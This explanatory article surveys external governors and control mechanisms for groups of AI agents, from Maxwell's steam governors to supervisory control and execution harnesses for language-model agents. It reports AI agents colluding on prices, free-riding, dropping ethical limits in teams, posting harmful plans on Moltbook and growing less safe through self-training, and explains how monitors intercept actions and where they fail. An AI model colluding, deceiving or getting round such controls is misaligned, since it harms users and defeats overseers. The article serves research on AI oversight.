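# External governors for groups of autonomous agents, and what they cost in autonomy and usefulness

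## What is an external governor for a group of autonomous agents?

An external governor is a mechanism outside a group of autonomous agents that observes what they do and intervenes when they break a rule. It is meant to make the group as a whole serve human goals. Traffic police govern drivers, and the scheduling software of a computing centre governs the programs that compete for its processors. Since 2025 researchers have also built governors for groups of agents that run on large language models, which are programs that are trained on text and can plan, write code and operate other software. Any governor takes some freedom away from the agents, and it may also increase or reduce how much the group gets done.

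An agent is anything that can act on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Philosophers disagree about whether agency also requires intentions or other mental states. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis on institutions for people and software, leaves that dispute open. It assumes only that agents act, that their actions affect one another, and that nobody can control them directly. This last assumption is rather strong for software, since an operator can usually rewrite a program or switch it off. It is more practical to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, meaning the range of actions an agent can still choose and carry out without being refused or overridden.

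An agent collective, or group, consists of several agents whose actions affect one another. The agents need not share a goal. For example, the robots of two rival delivery firms form a group if they use the same pavements. A group's usefulness is the value of what it achieves for the people it works for. Usefulness and autonomy can change independently. For example, a governor that removes an option an agent would only have misused reduces the agent's autonomy without making the group less useful.

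A governor is one of several ways to coordinate a group. King contrasts top-down governance with bottom-up control, in which a designer programs each agent to fit in with the rest. Bottom-up control works when one party owns all the agents. In an open system, where many programmers contribute agents and the membership changes, the operator cannot easily reprogram the agents and has to guide them from outside. Agents can also coordinate through in-system incentives, which are rewards, penalties or reputations that arise from their own dealings, as when fishermen stop trading with a neighbour who overfishes.

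### The governor's loop

Suppose three software agents work for one laboratory and share 100 processor-hours a day. By noon, agent A has used 45 hours and agent B has used 30. Agent C then asks for 35. The governor observes by reading the meter and the request, compares by adding 75 and 35 and finding the sum above the limit, and intervenes by refusing the request, cutting it to 25 hours or holding it until the next day. The monitor is the part that reads and adds but does not act on the result. C has done nothing unusual. It asked for less than A has already used, and the governor would have allowed the same request at nine in the morning. The limit applies to the group's total, so C cannot tell from its own records that its request would exceed the limit.

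In their 1989 survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham model the simplest form of this situation with two users of a single resource. Each user goes from idle to requesting the resource to using it, then back to idle. Together the users have nine joint states, and since either user may move next from each state, there are eighteen possible moves. If only one user may hold the resource at a time, one of the nine states is forbidden. A governor can enforce this rule by blocking two of the eighteen moves, namely each user's step from requesting to using while the other is using the resource. A cruder governor that also blocked requests from one user while the other was using the resource would be just as safe, but it would restrict the users more than safety requires.

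How often the governor observes also matters. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) placed a governance layer between a simulated robotic agent and its intended actions, and ran 1,000 randomised trials. The layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, but other methods that filter actions before they start did equally well. When conditions drifted during an action, the layer's detection rate was 61.3 per cent, against zero for the alternatives, and the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100 to 22.2 per cent. These simulations involved only one agent, so they are better evidence about how to build the loop than about groups.

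A governor's rules also need revising. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of enforcement with five functions. A detector identifies actions that a rule covers, an evaluator judges them and chooses a response, and an executor applies it. These three match the loop in the laboratory. The model adds a controller, which tracks whether earlier sanctions had any effect, and a legislator, which revises the rules based on that record. Without this slower loop, the laboratory's governor might turn C away every noon even though 25 hours are left unused every midnight.

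### Who writes the rule, who enforces it, and what it changes

The word "external" conflates three questions: who writes the rule, who enforces it, and whether enforcement acts on the agents' options, their payoffs or their information. In the laboratory, the governor removes one of C's options when it refuses a job. If it lets the job run and deducts twice the excess from C's allowance the next day, it changes a payoff. If it only posts the remaining balance where all three agents can read it, it changes their information, and C may then choose to postpone the job.

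A rule can come from outside a group and still depend on the agents to carry it out. Yan and colleagues give an example program with two software agents, Alice and Bob. The programmer's first rule gives Alice three seconds to complete a task and fines her 20 if she misses the deadline when there is no emergency. A second rule obliges Bob to collect ten times that fine, or 200, from Alice within two seconds. If Bob neglects this duty, the penalty is removal from the system, though no rule in the example obliges anyone to remove him. The programmer is outside the group, but Bob, who enforces the fine, belongs to it. The fine changes Alice's payoff, whereas removal would end all of Bob's options at once.

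Conversely, an enforcer can be wholly external and have no power over which options the agents have. King's example is a train ticket. On a railway without barriers, the company writes the rule and inspectors who are not passengers enforce it, but if they can only issue fines, anyone can still board without a ticket. Researchers have tried a similar arrangement on language-model agents in a simulated market, in which an outside authority issues fines.

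The job of writing the rules can also be divided. For networks of privately owned sensors, such as the microphones in people's phones, King proposes a small set of outer rules that require each network to collect useful data and to punish owners who supply false data. The people who run each network choose their own incentives, such as a market in data or a common pool.

Whether a mechanism counts as an external governor depends on who enforces the rule. If a group of agents votes for its own spending limit and has the computing centre apply it, the centre is an external governor even though the agents made the rule. A constitution, meaning a written set of behavioural rules given to the agents, is not a governor on its own, because nothing compares their behaviour with the text. The program with Alice and Bob is a hybrid. Yan and colleagues prefer such arrangements because, they argue, a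 central authority becomes impractical in large distributed systems and usually works by prevention, which limits autonomy. Scale is a fair objection to central enforcement, but prevention arguably is not, since the ticket inspector answers to a central authority and prevents nothing.

### Hard constraints and sanctions

The railway could also install a barrier that opens only for a ticket. This is a hard constraint, which makes breaking the rule impossible, and the literature calls it regimentation. A fine is a sanction, which leaves the agent able to break the rule but penalizes it if the violation is detected. Using sanctions is usually called enforcement, although Yan and colleagues use "enforcement" for both approaches and distinguish its "regimented" and "regulated" forms.

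King has two reservations about hard constraints. It is not always possible to build the barrier, and a barrier makes no allowance for exceptional circumstances. A device that caps a car's speed stops reckless drivers from speeding, but it also stops a driver who may have good reason to speed in an emergency. A fine leaves the decision to the driver, and the rule can include exceptions, as the one about Alice does. A designer can also write exceptions into a hard constraint, but only for circumstances they thought of beforehand.

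A sanction, by contrast, comes after the damage. If C values its 35 hours above the penalty, it will overspend and accept the penalty. That may be tolerable for a computing budget, or even welcome, because the hours go to the agent with the most pressing work. It suits a robot near people poorly because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a collision or a dropped object is irreversible. Sanctions also tend to depend on a hard constraint as a last resort, because nothing else stops an agent that ignores every penalty. In King's example, the guard puts a passenger off the train for refusing to pay the fine, and the last threat against Bob is also expulsion.

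Some hard constraints make an action invalid without physically preventing it. A chess player can push a rook diagonally across the board, but, as King notes, the institution of chess does not recognise the move. Similarly, agents can forge job vouchers, but a computing centre that ignores vouchers it did not issue gives them no processor time.

### From steam engines to language models

The term "governor" comes from engineering. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation traces it, through Latin, to the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the root of "cybernetics". In James Watt's governor for steam engines, two rotating arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up and narrow the steam valve. James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* gave a mathematical theory of these devices in 1868. It distinguished true governors from what Maxwell called moderators, whose resistance grows with speed. Under a moderator,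 the machine settles at the speed V + (P − R)/F, where V is the intended speed, P the driving power, R the resistance and F the strength of the correction. Some error therefore remains unless P equals R. A true governor keeps adding resistance as long as the machine runs too fast, so the error disappears.

That extra power brings a danger of its own. For a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built, Maxwell found that the motion is stable only if

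(F/M + Y/B) × (Y/B) > G/B

Here M and B are the inertias of the machine and of the governor's moving part, Y is the friction that damps the moving part, and G is the braking applied per unit of that part's movement. If G rises and Y does not, the inequality eventually fails and the corrections overshoot by more each time. This happened in Jenkin's machine, where the governor began to dance and the main shaft to jerk as he made the regulation more and more rapid. More governing power is therefore not always better, which is a useful warning for anyone who rations a computing budget. The analogy is limited, though, because an agent, unlike an engine, may plan around its governor.

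In the 1980s control theorists began to study systems that change through separate events, such as requests and breakdowns. They modelled these systems as finite automata (diagrams of states and moves, like the one with nine states above). Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall an anonymous reviewer who declared that such automata had no place in control engineering. The theory introduced the supervisor, an outside agent that disables certain events, whereas an ordinary controller forces them. Research on multi-agent systems in the 1990s and 2000s added social laws, which restrict all agents in advance so that they do not interfere with one another, and electronic institutions, which limit agents' dealings to fixed roles and scripted exchanges. Qin and colleagues name electronic institutions among the forerunners of their own governance layer.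 The layers that researchers have put around groups of language-model agents since 2025 are governors of the same general kind.

### A governor for one agent

Some recent governors watch a single agent. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues propose wrapping an AI agent of almost any design in three modules. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible in the current situation. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, then picks the specific action within those types that best serves its task. A guard blocks the action if it fits none of the permitted types. An outside moral advisor, who may be a human overseer or an expert committee, objects to particular decisions and gives reasons, which the moral module adds to its rules.

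The running example is a therapy assistant. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module has a rule that protects private data, including the patient's location, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the harm was foreseeable and that the assistant should have reported it, so the module gains a rule to report such harm, which outranks privacy. If the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, the duty to report conflicts with the patient's wish. No ranking settles that conflict, so reporting and not reporting are both permissible, and the decision-making module chooses. If it chooses to phone for help, the guard can still reject a call to a number that is not an emergency number.

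The design lets an outsider inspect and dispute the moral rules, which is hard to do when training has mixed them with everything else the agent has learned. Its weak points are the advisor and the guard. The rules can be no better than the advisor's feedback, and the guard has to determine whether a concrete step falls under an abstract type, which it may only be able to estimate. The evidence so far consists of two proofs of concept, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models. Jahn and colleagues have not yet measured how much performance the agent loses.

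GRACE has the full loop of a governor, but it governs only one agent. This matters for the laboratory because its three agents share a budget. If A, B and C each had a separate guard with a cap of 50 hours, all three would pass at 45, 30 and 35 hours, but the laboratory would overspend by ten hours. Lowering each cap to 33 hours would keep the laboratory within budget, but A would lose 12 hours even on days when B and C have no work. Guards that shared a running total would avoid both problems, and they would amount to a single governor for the group.

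## Why might well-behaved agents need outside control as a group?

A group can do harm even when no member does anything a single-agent rule would forbid, as in the laboratory with the shared processor budget. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of language-model agents that share an energy reserve, attributes the failure to the cumulative effect of many withdrawals. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but together they can deplete the reserve and leave less for the whole group later, which a monitor that checked withdrawals one at a time would miss.

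AI developers mostly try to align agents individually, which means training each one to act on the intentions and values of the people it serves. Whether a group of aligned agents is also aligned as a group depends on whose intentions each agent serves and whether the agents keep learning from one another.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to achieve it. In conflict, agents with different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Conflict in this broad sense includes overfishing a lake as well as war. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, and this usually harms a third party.

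In an experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The specialised drivers failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas untrained copies failed twice. Each driver followed a rule that works well where everyone shares it. Somebody has to choose one convention for both drivers, but it would need little enforcement because neither gains by departing from it.

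Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models fish from a shared lake, graze a common pasture or manage pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. The mechanism is more likely to still apply. When one agent begins to take too much, the others often respond by taking more themselves.

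German petrol stations provide a real-world case of collusion. From 2017, many adopted algorithms that adjust prices to competitors' prices, past prices and the weather. Adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally, and by 28 per cent where two stations competed. An inspector who looked at one station would see a firm responding to its competitor, as firms normally do. These algorithms were not language models, but *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulated markets in which language-model agents divided up the goods without being told to.

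Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect those improvements to ease conflict and collusion, which may get worse, because the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want. A more capable pricing algorithm, for example, is better at finding a profitable price, including a collusive one.

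### The public goods game

The pull between an agent's interest and the group's is easiest to see in a public goods game. In the version that Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, use, each of six agents receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all six, whether or not they contributed. An agent that contributes c tokens therefore earns

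10 − c + (1.5 / 6) × (total contributions)

Each contributed token grows to 1.5 tokens, which are split equally among the six agents, so each gets 0.25. The giver loses 0.75 tokens overall, while the other five gain 1.25 between them. An agent that only maximises its own tokens will therefore keep all 10, whatever the others do.

| Agents contributing all 10 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
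|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | – | 90 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 75 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 60 |

If all six agents contribute their 10 tokens, each earns 15. If one agent keeps its tokens, it still collects 12.5 from the pool and ends with 22.5, while the five contributors get 12.5 each. A second free-rider brings the contributors down to 10, the same as they would have had without the pool. If every agent keeps its tokens, each ends with 10.

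An outside authority could order each agent to contribute everything and check them one by one, but whether that order is good depends on facts about the game that can't be learned from any agent's conduct. With a multiplier of 0.75, for example, full contribution would leave each agent with 7.5 tokens instead of 10. The dilemma exists only when the multiplier is greater than 1 and less than the number of agents.

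Alignment solves this game if it means that every agent cares about the group's total, because each contributed token adds 0.5 to that total. It fails if the six agents serve six owners who each want as many tokens as possible. Six perfectly loyal agents would then earn each owner 10 tokens instead of the 15 available through full cooperation. Greater reasoning ability may not help either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models became free-riders in a seven-agent version, although full cooperation earned each agent 52 tokens and universal free-riding only 40.

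### The trilemma of isolated, self-evolving groups

The agents discussed so far have had fixed objectives and training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, consider agents that keep training on what they produce together. They claim that a society of such agents cannot have all three of these properties at once: continuous self-evolution (the agents keep improving through their own interactions), complete isolation (they receive no human labels, corrections or other outside input) and safety invariance (they stay aligned with human values throughout).

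The argument treats an agent as a probability distribution over all the texts it might produce. Safety is a distribution too, written π*, which gives every text the weight it ought to have by human standards. Wang and colleagues assume that π* puts nearly all its weight on a set of safe texts. They do not assume that anyone can write π* down or draw samples from it. They measure the group's distance from safety in round t by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

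D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / Pₜ(z)]

where the sum runs over all texts z and Pₜ(z) is the probability that the group produces z. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It is large when the group rarely produces texts to which π* gives a lot of weight.

In each round the agents together produce N texts, perhaps discard some by an internal test, and retrain on the rest. Isolation means that the group's next state depends on its present state and on chance, with no fresh input from π*. Anything the group will know about human standards tomorrow must therefore already be in its state today. A standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

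I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Θₜ is the agents' joint state in round t, and the mutual information I measures how much information that state contains about π*. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy may lose detail from the original but cannot recover any.

The next step concerns rare texts. If a set A of texts has probability P(A), the chance that N samples all miss it is (1 − P(A)) to the power N. With 1,000 samples, a kind of text with a probability of 1 in 100 will almost certainly turn up, but one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will be missing in 37 per cent of rounds. Retraining does nothing directly to preserve what is missing. Wang and colleagues then add an assumption. If the sample contains nothing from A or its neighbourhood, the expected probability of A in the next round is at most

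(1 − η) × Pₜ(A) + r

where η lies between 0 and 1 and r is a remainder. Rare safe responses, such as the right answer to an unusual medical emergency, would then tend to fade. Their probability would pass either to unsafe texts or to more common safe ones, and on this argument the divergence from π* grows in both cases.

### Must safety decay?

The inequality rules out a gain in information but allows the amount to stay constant forever, so the mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than Wang and colleagues' claim that the combination is impossible and the erosion of safety inevitable. An isolated group could keep a frozen copy of its original model and use it to screen every batch of training texts. The copy would lose nothing, however much the other agents changed, though it might screen poorly in situations unlike any in its training.

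The inequality also implies little about conduct, since an agent can have information about human standards and ignore it. It has a technical problem too, because Wang and colleagues define π* as a single fixed distribution, and the mutual information between a constant and anything else is zero. The inequality has content only if π* is treated as unknown and drawn from a range of possible standards.

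The step about rare texts is also conditional, because the bound forces a decline only when r is smaller than η × Pₜ(A), and Wang and colleagues do not say how large r is. The bound also covers only rounds in which the sample misses A, and A may gain probability in other rounds. The simplest possible learner does no filtering and sets its new probabilities to the frequencies in its last sample. For this learner, the expected probability of any set of texts stays the same from round to round, although chance eventually drives the actual probability to 0 or 1. If 99 per cent of the group's output is safe at the start, the output has a 99 per cent chance of ending up entirely safe, because sampling loses rare unsafe texts as readily as rare safe ones.

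A growing divergence also does not always mean danger. Agents that come to answer every request with the same polite refusal have moved far from π* and become useless, but they are not harmful.

The paper's formal corollary is weaker than its headline claim. Under the corollary, isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation if training reaches a stage at which parts of the safe set have become very rare. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues write that safety "cannot be presumed to be a conserved quantity" in such systems, and the argument does support that claim. The proof does not show that safety must decay in an isolated, self-training group, but nothing in such a group guarantees that its safety will last, which is a good reason to watch it.

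### The experiments and the Moltbook cases

How often decay happens is therefore an empirical question. Wang and colleagues ran two small self-evolving systems for 20 rounds each, with agents built on the language model Qwen3-8B. In one system, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. After each round, the researchers used an automated attack to try to make the agents comply with 50 harmful requests, and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions.

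Under reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Attacks succeeded more often, and the agents picked the one true answer less often. The system with memory became vulnerable to attacks more slowly but lost truthfulness faster, perhaps because the summaries passed errors from agent to agent.

These results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. The agents already gave rather harmful responses under attack, scoring 3.6 out of 5, so the experiment did not start with a safe group. It also had no comparison group that evolved with outside correction, so it cannot show that isolation caused the decline. Neither system learned in the way the theorem assumes, by fitting the most likely model to a sample of its own texts.

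*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a similar decline in individual models that trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety fell in all of them, and the loss grew as training continued. This makes the pattern more credible, but suggests that self-training can make a model less safe even when it is not part of a group. *SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier work on "misevolution" did not establish whether particular failures came from self-evolution or chance.

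Wang and colleagues also collected cases from Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site intended for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrine for it. Another posted steps for destroying human civilisation, and some of those who replied added details and called it academic exploration. As a joke, a third published what looked like a secret access key. Those who replied played along but also correctly advised replacing the key. When an agent proposed a language of 256 symbols to replace English between machines, others suggested improvements.

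The cases show that agents do not reliably correct one another, but they are poor evidence about isolated groups because Moltbook was not isolated. *MoltNet* (2026), another study of the site, cites an analysis of activity timing that found humans had started many of the viral episodes. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Wang and colleagues also give no evidence that the agents retrained on what they read.

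A few striking threads cannot show how common such behaviour was. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes a study of 39,026 posts that found language urging action in about 18 per cent of them but few toxic responses. According to *MoltNet*, posts urging action were more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. But *Form Without Function* also mentions an assessment of 19,802 posts that rated the site's risk as critical and found coordinated bots and widespread hostility to humans.

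### Filtering what the agents learn from

Wang and colleagues propose four remedies, none of which they tested. The most relevant is an outside verifier, which they compare to Maxwell's demon, the imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The verifier removes unsafe or false texts from the agents' interactions before any agent is retrained on them. It could apply fixed rules, such as keyword filters and checks against a knowledge base, which are fast and cheap but miss new kinds of harm. Alternatively, people could review part of the data, which catches subtler problems but is slow and expensive.

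Such a verifier is an unusual external governor because it restricts how retraining can change the agents but not what they say in the meantime. That may suit a group whose conversations are harmless, but it does nothing about an agent that causes damage before the next retraining. Because nobody can write π* down, the verifier also has to rely on a substitute, and the agents would learn the substitute's errors.

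The second remedy is to compare the agents periodically with the original model and, if they have drifted too far, partially reset them or return them to an earlier version. The third is to add diversity, by making the agents' output more random or by including some real-world data. The last is to make agents forget old material and to remove unsafe items from their memories. By the logic of the paper's inequality, outside data and human review can bring in new information about human standards, while randomness and forgetting add none and a reset can restore only what the original model had.

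### Better agents or better team design

A sceptic may attribute a group's misbehaviour to members that are not yet aligned well enough, or to a bad division of work. Both explanations have some experimental support. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model in ten consulting proposals and two software projects that set business goals against ethics. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on the company's published standards of conduct. On a seven-point ethics scale for the proposals, single agents led by 2.92 points, or by 2.27 after excluding every case in which an agent refused the job. Transcripts showed that agents with narrow tasks lost sight of ethical limits, and that colleagues stopped emailing agents that raised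 concerns.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a newer model, Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a task about treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as the sceptic would predict. In a task about recommending news articles, however, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap of 0.142 remained. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, but one scored poorly on ethics even alone and the other could not follow the team's procedures. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that no study of this kind has established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so perfectly aligned agents might still make a safe team.

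Later models make it harder to rely on that possibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested five Claude models on versions of the two software tasks. In the sepsis task, a manager and eight programmers had to build a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. The targets were deliberately incompatible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so meeting the first target, which meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients, would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

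The same experiments provide the best evidence for the argument from team design. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent sticks to its own part and leaves the safety of the whole to others. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. When the analysis accounted for testing, discovery of harm and attempted repairs, single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. In the news task, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

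Peer review and group chat did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to roughly the level of single agents with every model in the sepsis task and all but one in the news task. The safety lead observes, compares and intervenes much as a governor does, but it is a member of the team, so this result supports the view that good design can replace outside control.

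How far the result extends depends on the cause of the failure. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) argues for asking which failures each remedy can repair, since extra reasoning doesn't help agents that all receive the same unusable information, and institutions have drawbacks and failures of their own. The laboratory's agent C, for example, needs the posted balance, not more intelligence, and if it also cared about the shared budget, it would need no further control. A safety lead can work when one owner runs the whole team and can give one member authority over the others. Competing petrol stations have no common owner to appoint one, and each owner may want a collusive price.

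## How does a governor block forbidden actions?

A governor can block an action only if it stands between the agent and whatever the action would affect, so that a message, bid or command has no effect unless the governor passes it on. This is usually called mediation. Electronic institutions apply it to all messages between agents.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software that runs such institutions for agents whose programmers may have nothing to do with one another. All of an agent's messages pass through its own governor. The institution consists of scenes, such as a room where traders meet and another where they hold an auction. Each scene's script is a diagram of states, and the arrows leaving a state show which messages the agents in each role can send at that point. A message is valid if it matches one of these arrows and satisfies any condition on it. For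 example, an auction's designer could require that buyers accept only the lowest offer of a round. If a buyer tries to accept a higher one, its governor withholds the message, and the auction continues as if the buyer had sent nothing.

The governor needs an up-to-date copy of the scene's state, because a bid that is valid during a round may be invalid once the round ends. AMELI also controls movement between scenes, so an agent can leave a scene only at certain points and cannot enter one if its role there is already full. It records the obligations that some messages create, such as a duty to pay after a purchase, until the agent fulfils them. AMELI can run any institution that a designer specifies in its format, so new rules do not require new software.

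### One message from sender to receiver

In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu place a controller beside each agent and give all the controllers in a group the same law. The law is a function that takes an event at one agent, such as sending a message, and that agent's control state, and returns a list of operations for the controller to carry out. The control state is a small record that only the controller can change.

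One example is a database where a regulator gives each client a query budget. Each query uses one unit, and clients can give units to one another. If a client with three units sends a query, it has two left.

1. The query reaches the client's controller, which registers a "sent" event.
2. The controller looks up the budget and applies the law, which tells it to reduce the budget to two and forward the query.
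3. The query reaches the database's controller, which registers an "arrived" event and applies the same law.
4. The law tells this controller to deliver the query, and the database receives it.

If the client had no units left, the list of operations in the second step would be empty and the query would stop there.

Neither controller needs information about what the other clients are doing, yet together they limit the total load on the database. Transfers only move units between clients, so the clients cannot send more queries than the regulator has issued units for. The laboratory from the first section, whose agents A, B and C share 100 processor-hours a day, could use the same method. It would issue 100 one-hour units, and no controller would have to keep a running total. However, an idle agent would have to agree to give up its units, which a shared running total would not require.

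Minsky and Ungureanu prefer local controllers because a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck as the group grows and stops the whole group if it fails. A controller can run on its agent's own machine or elsewhere, and one controller can serve several agents. Local control suits budgets because each client can obey the rule without knowing anything about the others. Keeping two robots apart is harder with local control because the safety of one robot's step depends on where the other robot is.

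An agent can choose not to send its messages under the law, but the database accepts only messages that have passed through a controller, much as the computing centre ignores vouchers it did not issue. The design is meant to catch violations caused by bugs or ignorance of the rules, and Minsky and Ungureanu deal with deliberate violations in other papers. In *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, Minsky (2014) later proposed building this kind of control into a whole system, including its messages to and from the outside world. The controllers again ignore the components' code, which is convenient for language-model agents because nobody can predict their behaviour by reading their code.

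### Calculating which actions to refuse

In both systems, a person writes down which messages to let through. That becomes difficult when the danger is several steps ahead and the governor cannot control all of those steps. An action that is harmless in itself may lead to a state in which the governor can no longer rule out an accident. Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s, offers a way to calculate which actions to refuse.

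The calculation needs a model of the system with a finite set of states and a list of events that move it from one state to another. The supervisor can block controllable events, such as an agent's request to use a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the machine breaking down. The designer marks some states as forbidden and others as finished, meaning the task is over.

A supervisor specifies which controllable events it permits in each state, and it must always permit the uncontrollable ones. It is safe if no permitted sequence of events reaches a forbidden state. It is nonblocking if, from every state the system can reach, some permitted sequence leads to a finished state. Without the nonblocking condition, a supervisor that refused every controllable event would often count as a solution.

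The procedure works backwards from the forbidden states. It starts with K₀, which contains every state in Q except the forbidden ones, and repeats the step

Kⱼ₊₁ = Kⱼ without the states in which an uncontrollable event can lead out of Kⱼ

until nothing changes. The supervisor can keep the system safe from any state that is left, if necessary by refusing every request. The procedure then removes dead ends, which are states with no route to a finished state through the states that remain. Removing a dead end may leave another state with an uncontrollable exit into it, so the two kinds of removal alternate until neither finds anything. The resulting supervisor permits a controllable event if it leads to a surviving state and refuses it otherwise. If the initial state does not survive, no supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking.

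This supervisor is also maximally permissive, meaning it permits every action that any other safe and nonblocking supervisor could permit. Gu and Zhu (2026) prove this in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* by considering the set of all states the system can reach under any one such supervisor. None of these states is forbidden, no uncontrollable event leads out of the set, and each state has a path to a finished state that stays inside the set. The procedure therefore never removes any of them. Every action the other supervisor permits leads to a state in the set, so the calculated supervisor permits that action too.

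### A rollout that cannot be stopped

Gu and Zhu apply the procedure to an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, has it tested, scanned and approved, and then rolls it out. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and a state is forbidden if a new version went live during a freeze.

A simplified version of their model is small enough to prune by hand. The agent can start the rollout while releases are open, or cancel the task at any time before that. It cannot control when a freeze begins or ends. Once the rollout has started, the deployment system completes it without further action by the agent, so the supervisor cannot block completion. The middle column of the table shows what happens if completion puts the new version live. In the right-hand column, completion only stages the new version, and the agent has to publish it in a separate step.

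| State | Completion goes live | Separate publishing step |
|---|---|---|
| Ready, releases open | Kept, but start refused | Kept |
| Ready, releases frozen | Kept | Kept |
| Under way, releases open | Removed third | Kept |
| Under way, releases frozen | Removed second | Kept |
| Staged, releases open | – | Kept |
| Staged, releases frozen | – | Kept, but publishing refused |
| Went live with releases open | Kept, but unreachable | Kept |
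| Cancelled | Kept | Kept |
| Went live during a freeze | Removed first | Removed first |

In the middle column, the procedure first removes the forbidden state. It then removes the state where a rollout is under way during a freeze, because the rollout may complete at any moment. It also removes the state where a rollout is under way with releases open, because an incident could turn that state into the one just removed. The supervisor therefore has to refuse the start, and the agent can only cancel. This supervisor is safe, but it never lets the agent deploy anything. If the agent could not cancel, the two ready states would be dead ends, and no supervisor would meet both conditions.

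The fault lies in the deployment system, which gives no one a way to stop a release once it has begun, so any safe supervisor would have to refuse the start. With a separate publishing step, the procedure removes only the forbidden state, and the supervisor refuses only publishing during a freeze. A new version that reaches the staging area during a freeze can wait there until the freeze ends.

The full model, which includes the tests, the security scan and a human review, gives the same result. Without the separate step, the model has 30 states, of which 24 survive. The agent can reach 20 of those, and none of them contains a rollout. With the step, the model has 32 states, of which 30 survive, and the agent can deploy.

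If rollouts can never start, a human reviewer's approval can never be used, so any state that contains one is a dead end. In the version without a publishing step, the supervisor avoids these states by preventing the reviewer from approving anything, but software cannot veto a reviewer's decision. When Gu and Zhu treat the review and the test verdicts as uncontrollable, only six states remain, all of them finished. The initial state is not among them, so no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists.

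The result depends on sorting events correctly into controllable and uncontrollable. Gu and Zhu also ran the calculation assuming that the supervisor could prevent a rollout from completing. The design without a publishing step then seemed to work, as long as freezes could end and the agent could abort a rollout. In practice, such a supervisor would start rollouts and later be unable to stop them.

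### Approvals that are spent on use

Gu and Zhu developed this model for an execution harness, the software that receives a language model's tool calls, such as a command to deploy a patch, and either runs them or returns an error. The harness represents the state of the work as a Petri net, a diagram of places that can hold marks. Each possible action takes marks from some places and adds marks to others, and it can happen only if the marks it needs are present. A mark can stand for an approval, a unit of budget or a free lock.

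The harness runs a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

- The call names an action that the net assigns to this agent.
- A validator accepts the details of the call, for example by checking the recipient against an approved list.
- The marks that the action needs are present.
- The supervisor permits the action in the current state.

After a refusal the model can propose again, and these retries can make the most permissive supervisor a greater hindrance than a stricter one.

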